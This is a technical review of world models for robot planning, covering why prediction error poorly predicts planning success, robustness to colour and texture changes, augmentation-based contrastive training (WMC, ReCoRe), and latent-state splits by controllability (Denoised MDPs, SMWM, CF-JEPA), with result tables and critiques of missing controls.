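Maes and colleagues tested whether failed plans come with larger prediction errors than successful ones, as they should if planning fails because the model predicts badly. They ran 256 trials in each of four settings: expert episodes from the training data, expert episodes held out of training, random episodes, and random episodes with every property changed at once. Prediction error rose from the familiar settings to the unfamiliar ones, but within each setting the errors of successful and failed trials largely overlapped, for both LeWorldModel and PLDM.

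One reason is that a planner needs to rank plans correctly, which depends on more than the size of the model's errors. Suppose plan A would end 3 cm from the goal and plan B 5 cm from it. If the model overestimates both distances by 10 cm, the planner still chooses A. If the model instead overestimates A's distance by 1.5 cm and underestimates B's by 1.5 cm, it predicts 4.5 cm for A and 3.5 cm for B, so the planner chooses B.

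Prediction error also depends on the scale of the latent space, so a model whose encodings have collapsed together has tiny errors even when it performs badly. An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, trained LeWorldModel on the Two-Room navigation task without SIGReg, the loss term that prevents this collapse. The typical distance between encodings shrank from about 18 to 0.006, and success fell from over 96% to 33%.

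Nam and colleagues found the same mismatch between prediction error and planning success, without any collapse. They took models trained on the Two-Room task and tested them on new routes through the same rooms. For DriftWorld, a model that generates future images, the prediction error on these routes was about a hundredth of its error on the original task, yet its planning success fell from 90% to 73%. The two measures agreed better in tasks that involve pushing or gripping. Nam and colleagues suggest that an agent moving through open space can reach its goal in many ways, so a plan can succeed even when the predictions are inaccurate, while fewer plans work when the agent has to make contact with an object.

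Maes and colleagues conclude that planning failures are caused mainly by unfamiliar inputs rather than by the size of the prediction error. In their data, average error poorly predicts whether a plan will succeed. But the data don't establish the main cause, because the unfamiliar settings changed the encodings, the predictions and the task difficulty together. Low prediction error on recorded episodes is therefore weak evidence that a model can plan, and comparisons of world models need to test planning itself.

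### Failures without a change of colour

Nam and colleagues' AnyGoal benchmark changes the goal but keeps colours and physics the same. It has eight variants of four familiar tasks. Every position, angle and action stays within the range of the training data, and only their combinations are new. In expert recordings of Push-T, for example, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. In Avoid-T, the agent must reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it must lay the block across the painted target to form a plus sign, and in Anti-goal, it must push the block away from the target.

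Nam and colleagues also trained predictors that receive the true positions and angles instead of images, to separate vision from dynamics. The last column shows one of these, which is the same type of predictor as LeWorldModel's. The Sensorimotor World Model is closely related to LeWorldModel, with a training loss that requires the agent's action to be recoverable from successive latent states. All figures are success rates in per cent.

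| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | Sensorimotor World Model | Predictor with true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 84.7 | 74.0 | 84.7 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 11.3 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Stack-T | 46.0 | 40.7 | 32.0 | 70.7 |
| Anti-goal | 56.7 | 42.0 | 50.7 | 81.3 |

On Avoid-T, the predictor given the true state never failed, while LeWorldModel failed in almost three quarters of trials. LeWorldModel's latent state is probably the cause, either because the encoder represents the new combinations incorrectly or because distances in the latent space poorly reflect how close the system is to the goal. On Stack-T, even the predictor given the true state lost 22 points, so better vision alone would not solve the task. The same kind of predictor lost more in a robot arm task, where its success rate fell from 74% to 17% when the arm had to pull a peg out instead of inserting it.

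Avoid-T may also help explain the low starting rates in the stable-worldmodel table. An agent that acts at random probably touches the block less often than an expert, so many goals from random episodes would require moving through open space. DINO-WM did badly on both, scoring 11% on Avoid-T and 20% on random episodes.

The comparison with true states has limits. AnyGoal doesn't remove every visual difference, because a new combination of familiar positions can produce an image unlike any in training. Planning with true states is also not always easier. On the original cube task, the predictor with the true state succeeded in 30% of trials, while the Sensorimotor World Model succeeded in 73%.

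Part of the trouble may be that a model can predict expert recordings well without learning what actions do. Let π(s) be the action an expert takes in state s, and T(s, a) the state that follows action a. A predictor that ignores the action it receives and always outputs

T(s, π(s))

makes no errors on the expert's recordings. It fails once a planner asks about any other action. Nam and colleagues tested for this by replacing the recorded action with each of several alternatives and measuring how much LeWorldModel's internal representation changed. It changed less in the regions where experts nearly always act in the same way, although they note that low sensitivity doesn't prove the predictions wrong. If the model does use the state as a stand-in for the action, it relies on a correlation in the training data instead of a cause, and the correlation breaks when the goal changes. This is closer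 to the failure that the causal hypothesis describes than a recoloured canvas is.

A latent state can also represent a cause poorly in familiar scenes. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports a task with two balls, in which the agent steers one ball to a target without hitting the other. Distances between LeWorldModel's latent states correlated at 0.40 with differences in the other ball's position, but at almost exactly zero with differences in the controlled ball's position. The planner relies on those distances, so it had no reliable measure of progress. The test measured only distances, so a probe might still have recovered the controlled ball's position from the latent state.

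### Three explanations for the same drop

A drop after recolouring fits at least three explanations:

- The latent state contains colour or contrast, and the predictor uses it. The same push then leads to a different predicted movement on a red canvas.
- The encoder misreads unfamiliar pixels and places the block where it isn't.
- The encoder reads the current image well enough but misreads the goal image, so the planner aims for the wrong place.

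The hypothesis that spurious features make planning fail would gain direct support only if the predictor used colour. If the encoder misread the image instead, that would be an example of the encoder gap, which the theory of causal features does not resolve.

Results also depend on whether the goal image has the new colour. The platform can take both images from recoloured recordings, or recolour the live scene and take the goal from an ordinary recording. If both images have the new colour, some errors can cancel. For example, if the encoder places everything 3 cm too far left in both images, the distance between them stays correct. If only the current image has the new colour, the colour mismatch adds to the distance.

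The following test could separate the explanations:

1. Render the same simulator states in the old and the new colours.
2. Train a probe to read positions and angles from encodings of the old images, then apply it unchanged to encodings of the new ones.
3. Roll both sets of encodings forward under the same actions and compare the positions that the probe recovers from the predictions.
4. Plan again with the old encoding in place of the new one, first for the current image only and then for the goal image only.

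If the positions are wrong in step 2, the encoder is probably at fault. If they are correct in step 2 but diverge in step 3, the predictor probably uses colour. If replacing only the goal's encoding restores success, the goal image is the problem. If step 2 fails, a second probe trained on the new images would help explain why. If that probe succeeds, the latent state still contains the position, but in a form that did not occur in the predictor's training.

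No published study appears to have run this whole test on recoloured scenes, though several have run parts of it. In the LeWorldModel paper, Maes and colleagues trained probes on ordinary Push-T images. The probes' estimates correlated at 0.998 with the agent's position, 0.999 with the block's position and 0.990 with its angle, so the latent state contains these variables when the colours are familiar. They also changed an object's colour abruptly mid-episode. The model's prediction error did not rise significantly, whereas it did when an object jumped to a new place. This suggests that an object's colour affects the latent state less than a large jump does. Planning needs much finer accuracy than detecting a large jump, so the result is compatible with the collapse in planning success.

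An and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the goal image, by adding random noise to the recent camera images while keeping the goal image clean. LeWorldModel still lost 74.6 percentage points on Push-T, 41.0 on Reacher, 25.9 on Two-Room and 22.1 on the cube task. At least under noise, then, performance can drop sharply even when the goal image is not corrupted.

They also traced the effect of the noise through the model. For 128 moments in Push-T recordings, they compared the spread of 18 noisy versions of one moment with the distance to the nearest other moment. The median ratio of spread to distance was 1.41 at the encoder and 1.86 after eight predicted steps. Noisy images of one situation thus typically lay further apart than images of different situations. Prediction increased this overlap, but most of it was already present at the encoder.

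Their main measure, action-conditioned predictive consistency, is the distance between the rollouts from a clean and an altered image under the same actions. It limits how much the alteration can change a plan's cost. Let x and x̃ be the final states predicted from the clean and the altered image, r the distance between them, and g the encoding of the goal. The cost, which is the squared distance to the goal, changes by at most

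r · (‖x − g‖ + ‖x̃ − g‖).

For example, suppose plan A ends 2 units from the goal and plan B ends 4 units from it, so their costs (the squared distances) are 4 and 16. If the alteration moves each endpoint by half a unit, the costs change by at most 2.25 and 4.25, and the planner still picks A. If it moves them by more than one unit, the planner can pick B. The rollouts would diverge if the encoder got a position wrong or if the predictor used colour, so the measure can't identify the cause of a failure by itself. An and colleagues tested noise, blur and reduced resolution, and a uniform colour change may affect an encoder differently.

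Another approach is to update parts of the model after the shift. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026), whose tests include changes in object colour, compares updating only the predictor with updating both the predictor and the encoder. This comparison can help identify which part of the model is failing.

*MotionJEPA* applies probes and image decoders to models trained on scenes with a wood-textured background. Images decoded from LeWorldModel's latent states largely lost the objects in Two-Room and the cube task, while the broad structure of the background could still be recovered from the latent states of the paper's own model. The texture was present during training, so unfamiliar pixels can't explain the loss. LeWorldModel's latent state seems to have held too little information about the objects in those scenes, which is a different fault from wrongly encoding a canvas colour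 that was absent from training.

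## Experiments that train world models to ignore image edits

Many world models perform much worse when colours change, but most of them had no training signal that discouraged reliance on colour. One remedy is to give the encoder two differently coloured copies of the same image and penalise it if their encodings differ. In 2022, Poudel and colleagues used this method in WMC (World Model with invariant Causal features) and presented it as a way to learn causal features. WMC reached its goal in unfamiliar homes far more often than an ordinary world model. However, it also learned from depth data and extra textures, which may explain some of the improvement.

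### Edits as interventions on style

WMC relies on the assumption that certain image edits, known as data augmentation, change only the style (the spurious variables) and not the content (the causal ones). It does not search the data for the boundary between the two. The edits shift the image by a few pixels, blur it, alter its colours, turn it grey or cover a patch of it.

Each edit stands in for an intervention. Recolouring the pixels, for example, is meant to produce the image that a camera would have taken after someone repainted the wall. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, give the condition for this to work. If f is the process that turns content c and style s into an image, then

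edit(f(c, s)) = f(c, s′),

where s′ is the changed style. In words, editing the picture must have the same result as changing the style in the world and then taking the picture.

Real edits meet this condition only roughly. A tint over the whole image resembles a coloured lamp more than a repainted wall, because it also changes the floor. WMC covers patches 30 to 50 pixels across in a 120 by 160 image, so a square patch hides 5% to 13% of the view and can remove content such as a chair leg.

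The training step that uses the edits is called contrastive learning:

1. Take a recorded image and make two randomly edited copies.
2. Encode one copy as q and the other as k₊.
3. Encode edited copies of other images as k₁, k₂ and so on.
4. Adjust the encoder to reduce the loss

L = −log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / (exp(qᵀWk₊) + Σᵢ exp(qᵀWkᵢ)) ].

The learned matrix W turns two encodings into a similarity score. With one matching copy and two other images, the loss is 0.24 if the copy scores 2 and the others score 0, and 1.10 if all three score the same. Lowering the loss therefore trains the encoder to give copies of one image similar encodings and different images less similar ones. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so Poudel and colleagues use only every fifth frame to make the other images more distinct.

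von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove that an ideally trained encoder of this general kind keeps all the content and none of the style. The proof assumes that every edit leaves the content exactly as it was and that each image determines both its content and its style. Edits thus remove part of the ambiguity between latent codes. If the only variables are a block's position and a lamp's brightness, and the edits change only the brightness, the encoder has to keep the position and drop the brightness. With several content variables, such as position and size, the code may still mix them with each other.

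In this theorem, "content" means whatever the edits leave unchanged. The theorem does not address whether this content causes the next state or the reward.

### Depth as a training target

WMC is a modified DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. Dreamer normally reconstructs the image, which requires the encoder to keep a wall's colour, but the contrastive loss penalises the encoder for keeping it. WMC therefore predicts a depth image instead, which gives the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel. Repainting a wall does not change these distances. Poudel and colleagues also avoid edits that resize the image, because an object's apparent size is a clue to its distance.

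The total loss adds four terms: the contrastive loss, the error in predicted depth, the error in predicted reward, and Dreamer's usual penalty for a mismatch between the predicted latent state and the encoder's. The simulator supplies the true depth during training. Afterwards the robot needs only a colour camera. (Depth can also come in at the planning stage. *An Efficient and Multi-Modal Navigation System with One-Step World Model* (2026) presents a system that predicts future images and runs a pretrained depth estimator on them.)

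Poudel and colleagues say that the representation collapses without the depth target, because training the policy does not update the encoder and the contrastive loss alone gives it too little guidance. In their tests, a version without depth almost never reached the goal. They infer the collapse from this success rate and do not report a probe of the latent state. But the contrastive loss already penalises an encoder that maps every image to the same vector, so the encodings need not have collapsed in that sense. They might have differed from room to room and still lacked the distance information needed for steering.

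### Navigation in unfamiliar homes

The main experiment uses iGibson, a simulator with 15 floors of furnished homes, modelled on real ones but with textures designed by artists. A small wheeled robot has to drive to a goal, using a camera image, its own location and speed, and the goal's location. The robot trained on 12 floors from five buildings and was tested on the other three floors, along with textures held out from 22 kinds of material, such as wood, tiles and carpet.

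The table shows the percentage of successful trips on the test floors, averaged over three training runs. RAD and CURL are model-free, so they learn a policy without a world model. Both train on edited images, and CURL adds a contrastive loss.

| Model | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| DreamerV2 predicting depth instead of images | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| DreamerV2 with depth and augmentation | 7.0 | 33.2 |
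| CURL | 4.6 | 31.4 |
| RAD | 0.5 | 36.3 |
| WMC | 22.3 | 47.2 |

WMC succeeded most often at both stages, but adding depth and augmentation to DreamerV2 closed about 70% of the gap after 500,000 steps, raising its success rate from 1.4% to 33.2%. Depth without augmentation helped very little. RAD, which uses neither a world model nor depth data, did slightly better than DreamerV2 with both additions. Judging by the paper's second measure, which discounts each success by the length of the detour, RAD also took more direct routes than WMC when it succeeded.

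The test changes the rooms and the textures together, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from appearance. The paper also gives no success rates for the training homes, so DreamerV2 may have scored 1.4% because it never learned the task, rather than because it failed to transfer what it learned. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when a correlation from training no longer holds.

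### What happens without the texture replay

WMC also had the advantage of what Poudel and colleagues call action replay, which they describe only briefly, as texture randomisation. It appears to repeat recorded actions in the simulator with new surface textures, so the encoder gets images of the same situation in different materials. This is a real intervention inside the simulator, because the textures change while the walls and furniture stay in place. It also exposes the model to many more textures than the original recordings do.

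The researchers ran ablations, which are versions of the model with a component removed or replaced. These are the success rates on each test floor after 500,000 steps:

| Model | Ihlen 0 | Ihlen 1 | Rs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMC | 58.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 47.2 |
| WMC without replay | 45.1 | 11.5 | 26.8 | 27.8 |
| WMC without replay or depth | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| WMC predicting images instead of depth | 28.6 | 6.6 | 22.3 | 19.1 |
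| DreamerV2 with depth and augmentation | 38.0 | 9.0 | 52.7 | 33.2 |

Without replay, WMC's average fell by 19 points, to below that of DreamerV2 with depth and augmentation. Poudel and colleagues don't say directly whether the DreamerV2 model had replay, which matters for interpreting this result. But they describe the comparison between these two models as one between self-supervised learning and "just data augmentation", which implies that neither had replay.

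If so, WMC's 14-point lead over this baseline combines the effects of the contrastive loss and the replay. The fairer comparison is 27.8% with the contrastive loss against 33.2% without it. The paper doesn't include a DreamerV2 model with depth, augmentation and replay, the matched control needed to isolate the effect of the contrastive loss in the full system.

The lower average doesn't show that the contrastive loss is harmful. WMC without replay was ahead on two of the three floors but far behind on the third, Rs, where the other models with depth and augmentation did best. With three training runs and no reported error bars, one bad run could explain the Rs result. After 100,000 steps, WMC without replay led on all three floors and averaged 13.1%, against 7.0% for the baseline. Poudel and colleagues suggest that the additional loss makes optimisation harder but is still worthwhile when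 data are scarce. The model-free results fit this explanation, since CURL, which has a contrastive loss, was ahead of RAD at 100,000 steps and behind it at 500,000.

The benefit of depth is clearer. Predicting images instead of depth cut WMC's success rate from 47.2% to 19.1%, with the other components apparently unchanged. But predicting depth does more than discourage reliance on colour. It also trains the encoder to estimate how far away the nearest obstacle is at every pixel, which a robot needs to know in familiar rooms too. The depth target therefore labels a causal variable that the model would otherwise have to discover.

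### ReCoRe's stronger results

*ReCoRe* (Poudel, Pandya and colleagues, 2024), the successor to WMC, has almost the same design and uses the same test floors and held-out textures, but it makes a more modest claim. The title no longer contains the word "causal". In a December 2023 version, Poudel and colleagues gave their aim as learning invariant features, "if not the truly causal features", but they also dropped that phrase from the final version.

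Poudel and colleagues added a comparison with a DreamerV2 world model trained on image features from Grounding DINO, a large network pretrained to find objects described in words. The table gives average success rates on the iGibson test floors.

| Model | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| DreamerV2 with augmentation | 5.5 | 13.0 |
| DreamerV2 with Grounding DINO | 37.1 | 50.0 |
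| ReCoRe | 36.0 | 59.7 |
| ReCoRe without contrastive loss or augmentation | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| ReCoRe without contrastive loss, with augmentation | 4.9 | 22.1 |
| ReCoRe without depth | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| ReCoRe predicting images instead of depth | 12.4 | 19.2 |

The contrastive loss appears much more valuable here than in the 2022 paper. Removing it but keeping depth and augmentation lowers success from 59.7% to 22.1% at 500,000 steps, whereas in the closest comparison in the 2022 paper, the model without it did slightly better.

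Several details make the new estimate uncertain. The version without the contrastive loss seems to have the same ingredients as the 2022 DreamerV2 model with depth and augmentation, yet it scored 22.1% while the 2022 model scored 33.2%. ReCoRe's lead would be 26.5 points rather than 37.6 if measured against the higher score. The paper does not say whether ReCoRe's training included the texture replay, which had added 19 points to WMC's score. It also does not explain why ReCoRe did so much better than WMC.

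Some of the ablation results may come from the earlier project, in 2022. The ablation without depth and the one with images instead of depth have the same success rates at 500,000 steps as the 2022 runs on every test floor. The 2022 run without depth had no replay, but the one with images did, judging by its label. The ablations may therefore differ from the full model in more than the named component.

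A third system from the same group gives some independent evidence that the contrastive loss helps when the robot has little experience to learn from. *LanGWM* (Poudel, Pandya and colleagues, 2023) also trained a world model to predict depth from edited images, but without a contrastive loss. It hid up to three objects in each image and gave the encoder short descriptions of what was missing. After 100,000 steps, this model succeeded in 6.8% of trips on the same test floors, and in less than 2% when the descriptions were blank. The group's three models with depth and augmentation but no contrastive loss scored between 4.9% and 7.0% at this stage, while WMC scored 13.1% even without replay. However, LanGWM is not a matched control, because it has a different type of encoder.

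### Scanned homes and control tasks

Poudel and colleagues also tested ReCoRe on Gibson, a collection of 3D scans of real buildings. The models trained on iGibson's artificial textures, then were tested on five scanned scenes without further training. After 500,000 training steps, ReCoRe succeeded in 71.9% of trips, compared with 60.3% for the Grounding DINO model and 30.2% for RAD. After 100,000 steps, ReCoRe and the Grounding DINO model were nearly equal, at 41.6% and 40.8%.

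The scanned scenes are a more convincing change of appearance than swapping one artist's texture for another, but they test only perception, because the robot and its movements were still simulated. There were no ablations on these scenes, so the results support the system as a whole but don't show how much the contrastive loss, the depth target or the augmentation contributed. The 2022 model had averaged about 49% on the same scenes, and in one of them CURL did slightly better.

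The Grounding DINO model scored 50.0% on the iGibson test floors without ReCoRe's contrastive loss or depth target, which shows that a world model can gain much of this robustness from good visual features. ReCoRe's higher score shows that a smaller network with suitable training can do better, at least on this task. In both cases, the improvement could come mainly from encoding unfamiliar images correctly rather than from a better choice of variables.

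Poudel and colleagues also tested ReCoRe on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated tasks such as walking and balancing. These results don't measure robustness to shift, because training and evaluation use similar scenes, and the researchers' conference slides label them "In-Distribution". But the results show how much the choice of prediction target matters. Depth was not available for these tasks, so the researchers trained one version of ReCoRe to remove noise from images and another to mark which pixels belong to which object. On the Reacher task, after 100,000 steps, the first version earned an average reward of 327 and the second earned 982.

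Since appearance did not change in this test, the better target must have improved learning itself. Some of the benefit of depth in the navigation test may also come from better learning.

### What the designer has to know

The 2022 paper justifies its method with invariant causal prediction, a method for finding inputs whose relation to an outcome stays the same across environments. The contrastive loss instead requires the encoding of an image to stay the same after an edit, and it never compares that encoding with an outcome.

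A feature can meet the second condition and still be spurious. Suppose every open doorway in the training homes has a rug in front of it. The rug is still visible after a change of colour or a slight blur, so the encoder can keep it as content. A robot that has learned to head for rugs will fail in a home where the rugs lie elsewhere. None of WMC's edits targets this correlation, because nobody specified that rugs are irrelevant.

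Poudel and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method can learn from a single environment, whereas methods such as that of Zhang and colleagues need several. The designer supplies the information that several environments would have provided, by deciding that colour and fine texture don't matter and that distance does. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe the human choice of edits as arguably a form of weak supervision. Encoding causal knowledge that somebody already has can be very useful in practice, but good results with this method do not show that a world model can discover causes by itself. The 2022 paper also notes that the method does not deal with hidden confounders.

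The designer's knowledge is specific to the task. For example, a robot might have to take red crates to one bay and green crates of the same shape to another. Turning an image grey removes the hue, so the contrastive loss rewards the encoder for leaving hue out of the latent state. If the colours are equally common and nothing else distinguishes the crates, a robot without this information can choose the right bay only half the time. Depth doesn't help, because the crates have the same shape. Predicting the reward does encourage the encoder to keep the colour, so the outcome depends on which part of the loss has more influence. For this task, a designer should leave out grey images and strong changes of hue.

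WMC pads each image by 10 pixels and crops it at random, which treats slight changes in where things appear as style. Those changes should matter little to a robot crossing a room, but they could matter a great deal to one that has to put a peg in a hole.

Ilse and colleagues propose a way to choose the edits from data. They train a classifier to recognise which environment an image came from, repeat this with each candidate edit applied to the images, and select the edits that make the classifier least accurate. If the environments differ only in irrelevant ways, these edits hide the irrelevant differences. The researchers warn that this assumption usually cannot be checked in a real application, and that an edit may also damage features that matter. They argue that such an edit can still help if it weakens the spurious features more than the useful ones.

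The procedure could go wrong on the robot's two recording sessions, one with large blocks on a dark table and the other with small blocks on a pale one. A classifier can recognise the session from either the table's colour or the blocks' size, so it can still do so after an edit that hides only one of them. Recolouring and rescaling would therefore score about the same, and the procedure selects all edits that tie for the best score. Training on both would teach the encoder to ignore the table's colour, but also the block's size, which determines how far it slides.

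## Experiments that separate controllable and reward-relevant parts of the state

WMC and ReCoRe depend on a designer who knows which visual changes are irrelevant. Some of that knowledge could instead come from the agent's recorded actions, which show what it can influence, and its rewards, which show what affects its success. Several world models use actions, rewards or both to divide the latent state into parts, some of which the planner can ignore.

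### Four kinds of information

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts the contents of a scene by whether the agent's actions affect them and whether they affect the reward. In the paper's example, a person wants to let as much sunlight as possible into a room.

| | Reward-relevant | Reward-irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | the curtain | a bird that flies off when the curtain opens |
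| Uncontrollable | the weather | a plane in the distance |

Other methods of the period used only one of these distinctions. Task Informed Abstractions (TIA, 2021) separates what predicts the reward from what does not. Iso-Dream (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) models controllable and uncontrollable changes in separate branches.

Wang and colleagues keep only information that is both controllable and reward-relevant, which here means the curtain. The weather affects how much light comes in, but opening the curtain fully is best on any day. More generally, they show that a planner can ignore an uncontrollable variable under two conditions. The variable must not influence the controllable part of the state, and its effect on the reward must be a separate term in a sum:

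reward = r_x(x) + r_y(y),

where x is the part of the state used for planning and y the uncontrollable part. No action changes r_y, so it does not affect the ranking of plans. Wind does not meet the first condition for a sailor, because it moves the boat.

A small change to the curtain task makes the weather matter. Suppose the person wants a brightness of exactly 5 units, and the light outside is 10 units on sunny days and 5 on dull days, which are equally common. The curtain should be half open on sunny days and fully open on dull ones. A planner that ignores the weather does best on average by always leaving the curtain half open, but the room is then 2.5 units too dark on dull days.

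IFactor (2023) covers such cases. According to *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026), IFactor uses the same four categories, allows causal influences between them, and proves that they are identifiable in blocks under certain assumptions. This means that data can separate the four blocks, although the variables within a block may remain mixed. The theory also shows that learning a good policy requires all the reward-relevant variables, including the uncontrollable ones that Denoised MDPs discard.

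The two theories conflict less than this suggests. When the person wants a fixed brightness, the reward is no longer a sum of separate terms, so a Denoised MDP that fits the data correctly must keep the weather in x. In practice, training may still put the weather in y, where the policy can't access it.

### How a Denoised MDP separates signal from noise

The Denoised MDP is a Dreamer-style model that reconstructs each image from x and y together. Only the predictor for x receives the agent's actions. This structure alone does not force a useful split, because the model could put everything in x and leave y empty. Wang and colleagues therefore make information more expensive to store in x:

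loss = reconstruction error + α · (KL_x + β · KL_y), with β between 0 and 1.

The reconstruction error covers both the image and the reward. Each KL term measures how much information its part of the state takes from the current image beyond what the predictor for that part already provided. With β = 1/4, the loss penalises information in x four times as heavily as information in y. Storing a background video in y therefore adds less to the loss than storing it in x. A robot arm is harder to store in y, because the predictor for y doesn't receive the actions and would often be wrong about where the arm goes next.

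In one test, a simulated robot had to press a button that turned the picture on a large television green. The television played unrelated videos, the camera shook and the lights flickered. Images decoded from x showed changes in the arm, the button, a lamp on the desk and the greenness of the screen, while the model encoded the content of the videos in y. It therefore separated the screen's greenness from the video content even though both affected the same pixels, which a method that cuts the image into regions could not do.

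Wang and colleagues also compared three world models on simulated control tasks with several kinds of distractor. The table shows average scores over three tasks. In the "noisy reward" scenes, the reward included an error that depended on the brightness of a background patch.

| Scene | Denoised MDP | TIA | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 801 ± 97 | 770 ± 97 | 849 ± 137 |
| Video background | 598 ± 118 | 407 ± 225 | 228 ± 103 |
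| Video and noisy reward | 563 ± 143 | 261 ± 200 | 212 ± 90 |
| Video and shaking camera | 254 ± 114 | 152 ± 161 | 99 ± 28 |

The Denoised MDP did best in all the scenes with distractors. However, the researchers trained and evaluated each model in the same kind of scene, so the distractors in training and testing matched. With a shaking camera, the model-free method CURL scored 390, probably because its training included randomly shifted images, which resemble camera shake. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) later described the Denoised MDP's performance with distractors as moderate and more variable.

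Wang and colleagues also tested only half of the four-way split. They used the version with x and y, which separates the state by controllability alone. A fuller version has a third part for controllable things that do not affect the reward, such as the bird, but it took longer to train and sometimes performed worse.

### Finding the controllable part from actions

A JEPA world model has no decoder and often no rewards, but its recordings do include actions. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, use these to shape the latent state. Their model, SMWM, drops LeWorldModel's SIGReg term and instead minimises

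‖g(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · ‖h(z_t, z_{t+1}) − a_t‖².

The first term, the forward loss, is LeWorldModel's prediction error, with g as the predictor. The second is an inverse dynamics loss, in which a small network h predicts the action from two successive latent states. If the encoder collapsed, h could do no better than predict the average action, so the inverse loss replaces SIGReg as the term that discourages collapse.

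SMWM also favours controllable features. Suppose an image shows one dot that the agent moves and another that moves at random. The random dot carries no information about the action, and its next position is unpredictable, so storing it would raise the forward loss without lowering the inverse loss. In a test of this kind, almost all the variation in SMWM's 64-number latent state lay along two directions, matching the two coordinates of the controlled dot. With two independently controlled dots, the number of directions rose to four.

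The argument assumes that the distractor is unpredictable, so it does not cover the static backgrounds that other JEPA models can store.

The inverse loss can even train the encoder to store a spurious feature. Suppose a human operator always pushed left when a warning lamp was on. Information about the lamp would then improve h's prediction of the action, although the robot can't control the lamp and the lamp doesn't move the block. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that biased recordings could have this effect, but their experiments did not include such a case. It would be close to a broken correlation if the operator's habit later changed.

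### CF-JEPA and its divided latent state

Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, give uncontrollable content its own part of the latent state instead of relying on the encoder to discard it. They divide LeWorldModel's 192 numbers into a controllable part z^c with 128 and an uncontrollable part z^u with 64. Training combines four losses:

- **Forward loss.** One network predicts the next z^c from the current z^c and the action. Another predicts the next z^u from the current z^u alone.
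- **Inverse loss.** A network guesses the action from two successive values of z^c, which encourages the encoder to put the effects of actions there.
- **Adversarial loss.** Another network tries to guess the action from two successive values of z^u. The encoder receives the reverse of that network's training signal, so it learns to remove the clues that made a correct guess possible.
- **SIGReg.** This term is the same as in LeWorldModel.

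The planner compares only z^c with the goal. The recordings contain no rewards, so CF-JEPA makes no distinction between reward-relevant and reward-irrelevant features.

Byrd and colleagues added coloured rectangles as distractors, which slide along the edges of the image without covering the task. The table gives success rates with no rectangles and with two.

| Task | LeWorldModel, clean | SMWM, clean | CF-JEPA, clean | LeWorldModel, two | SMWM, two | CF-JEPA, two |
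|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Push-T | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Cube | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Two-Room | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The training images contained the same number of rectangles as the test images, so this too is a test with matched distractors.

In clean scenes, CF-JEPA scored much lower than LeWorldModel on Reacher (0.61 against 0.86). Part of this gap may come from differences in the experimental set-up, because Byrd and colleagues copied the clean scores of the other two models from the original papers. When Ivashkov and colleagues trained SMWM and a SIGReg version with the same encoder and predictor, the two did about equally well on Reacher.

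With two rectangles, CF-JEPA clearly outperformed SMWM only on Reacher, whose thin arm fills little of the image. On the other tasks, the divided state helped only when there were many more rectangles. With 64 rectangles on Push-T, CF-JEPA succeeded in 57% of trials and SMWM in 27%. With 32 rectangles in Two-Room, CF-JEPA succeeded in 82% and SMWM in 46%. SMWM's results also varied widely, because some training runs collapsed completely while others only got worse.

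Byrd and colleagues measured collapse on Reacher with the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of directions in the latent space that vary substantially. Two rectangles reduced the ratio from 48.2 to 2.2 for LeWorldModel, from 3.7 to 1.0 for SMWM, and from 42.3 to 12.9 for CF-JEPA. A ratio of 1.0 means almost all the variation lies along a single line, which cannot represent an arm with two joints.

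CF-JEPA's advantage could come from having two safeguards against collapse rather than from separating what the agent controls. LeWorldModel has SIGReg but no inverse loss, SMWM has an inverse loss but no SIGReg, and CF-JEPA has both. The comparison lacks a matched model with both losses and an undivided latent state, which is needed to test whether the division itself prevents collapse.

The division seems to affect where information goes. An image decoder recovered the Reacher arm clearly from z^c but only as a blur from z^u. On Push-T, CF-JEPA did better with rectangles (0.87) than without (0.78). Byrd and colleagues suggest that SIGReg forces z^u to hold something, and that a clean Push-T scene contains nothing uncontrollable, so useful information ends up in z^u, which the planner ignores. Consistent with this, probes recovered the block's position and angle from z^c more accurately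 after training with rectangles. The model trained with rectangles still scored 0.87 when tested without them, which is a mild change of appearance.

The Cube results are limited evidence about perception, because success did not fall even when the researchers covered the whole scene or pointed the camera away from the robot. In this task the actions set the gripper's position directly, so a planner needs the goal image but not the current one. Byrd and colleagues therefore added a reaching task in which the robot must infer its arm's angles from the image. With 16 rectangles and a tolerance of 6 cm, CF-JEPA scored 0.83, SMWM 0.79 and LeWorldModel 0.55. At 2 cm the scores were 0.35, 0.22 and 0.21 respectively, with a standard deviation of 0.12 for CF-JEPA over three training runs.

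### Uncontrollable causes that a plan needs

CF-JEPA assumes that the uncontrollable part of the scene never affects the controllable part. Byrd and colleagues point out that a person working beside the robot breaks this assumption. The robot doesn't control the person's arm, but the arm can block the robot's path. If the arm is represented only in z^u, the planner can't account for it.

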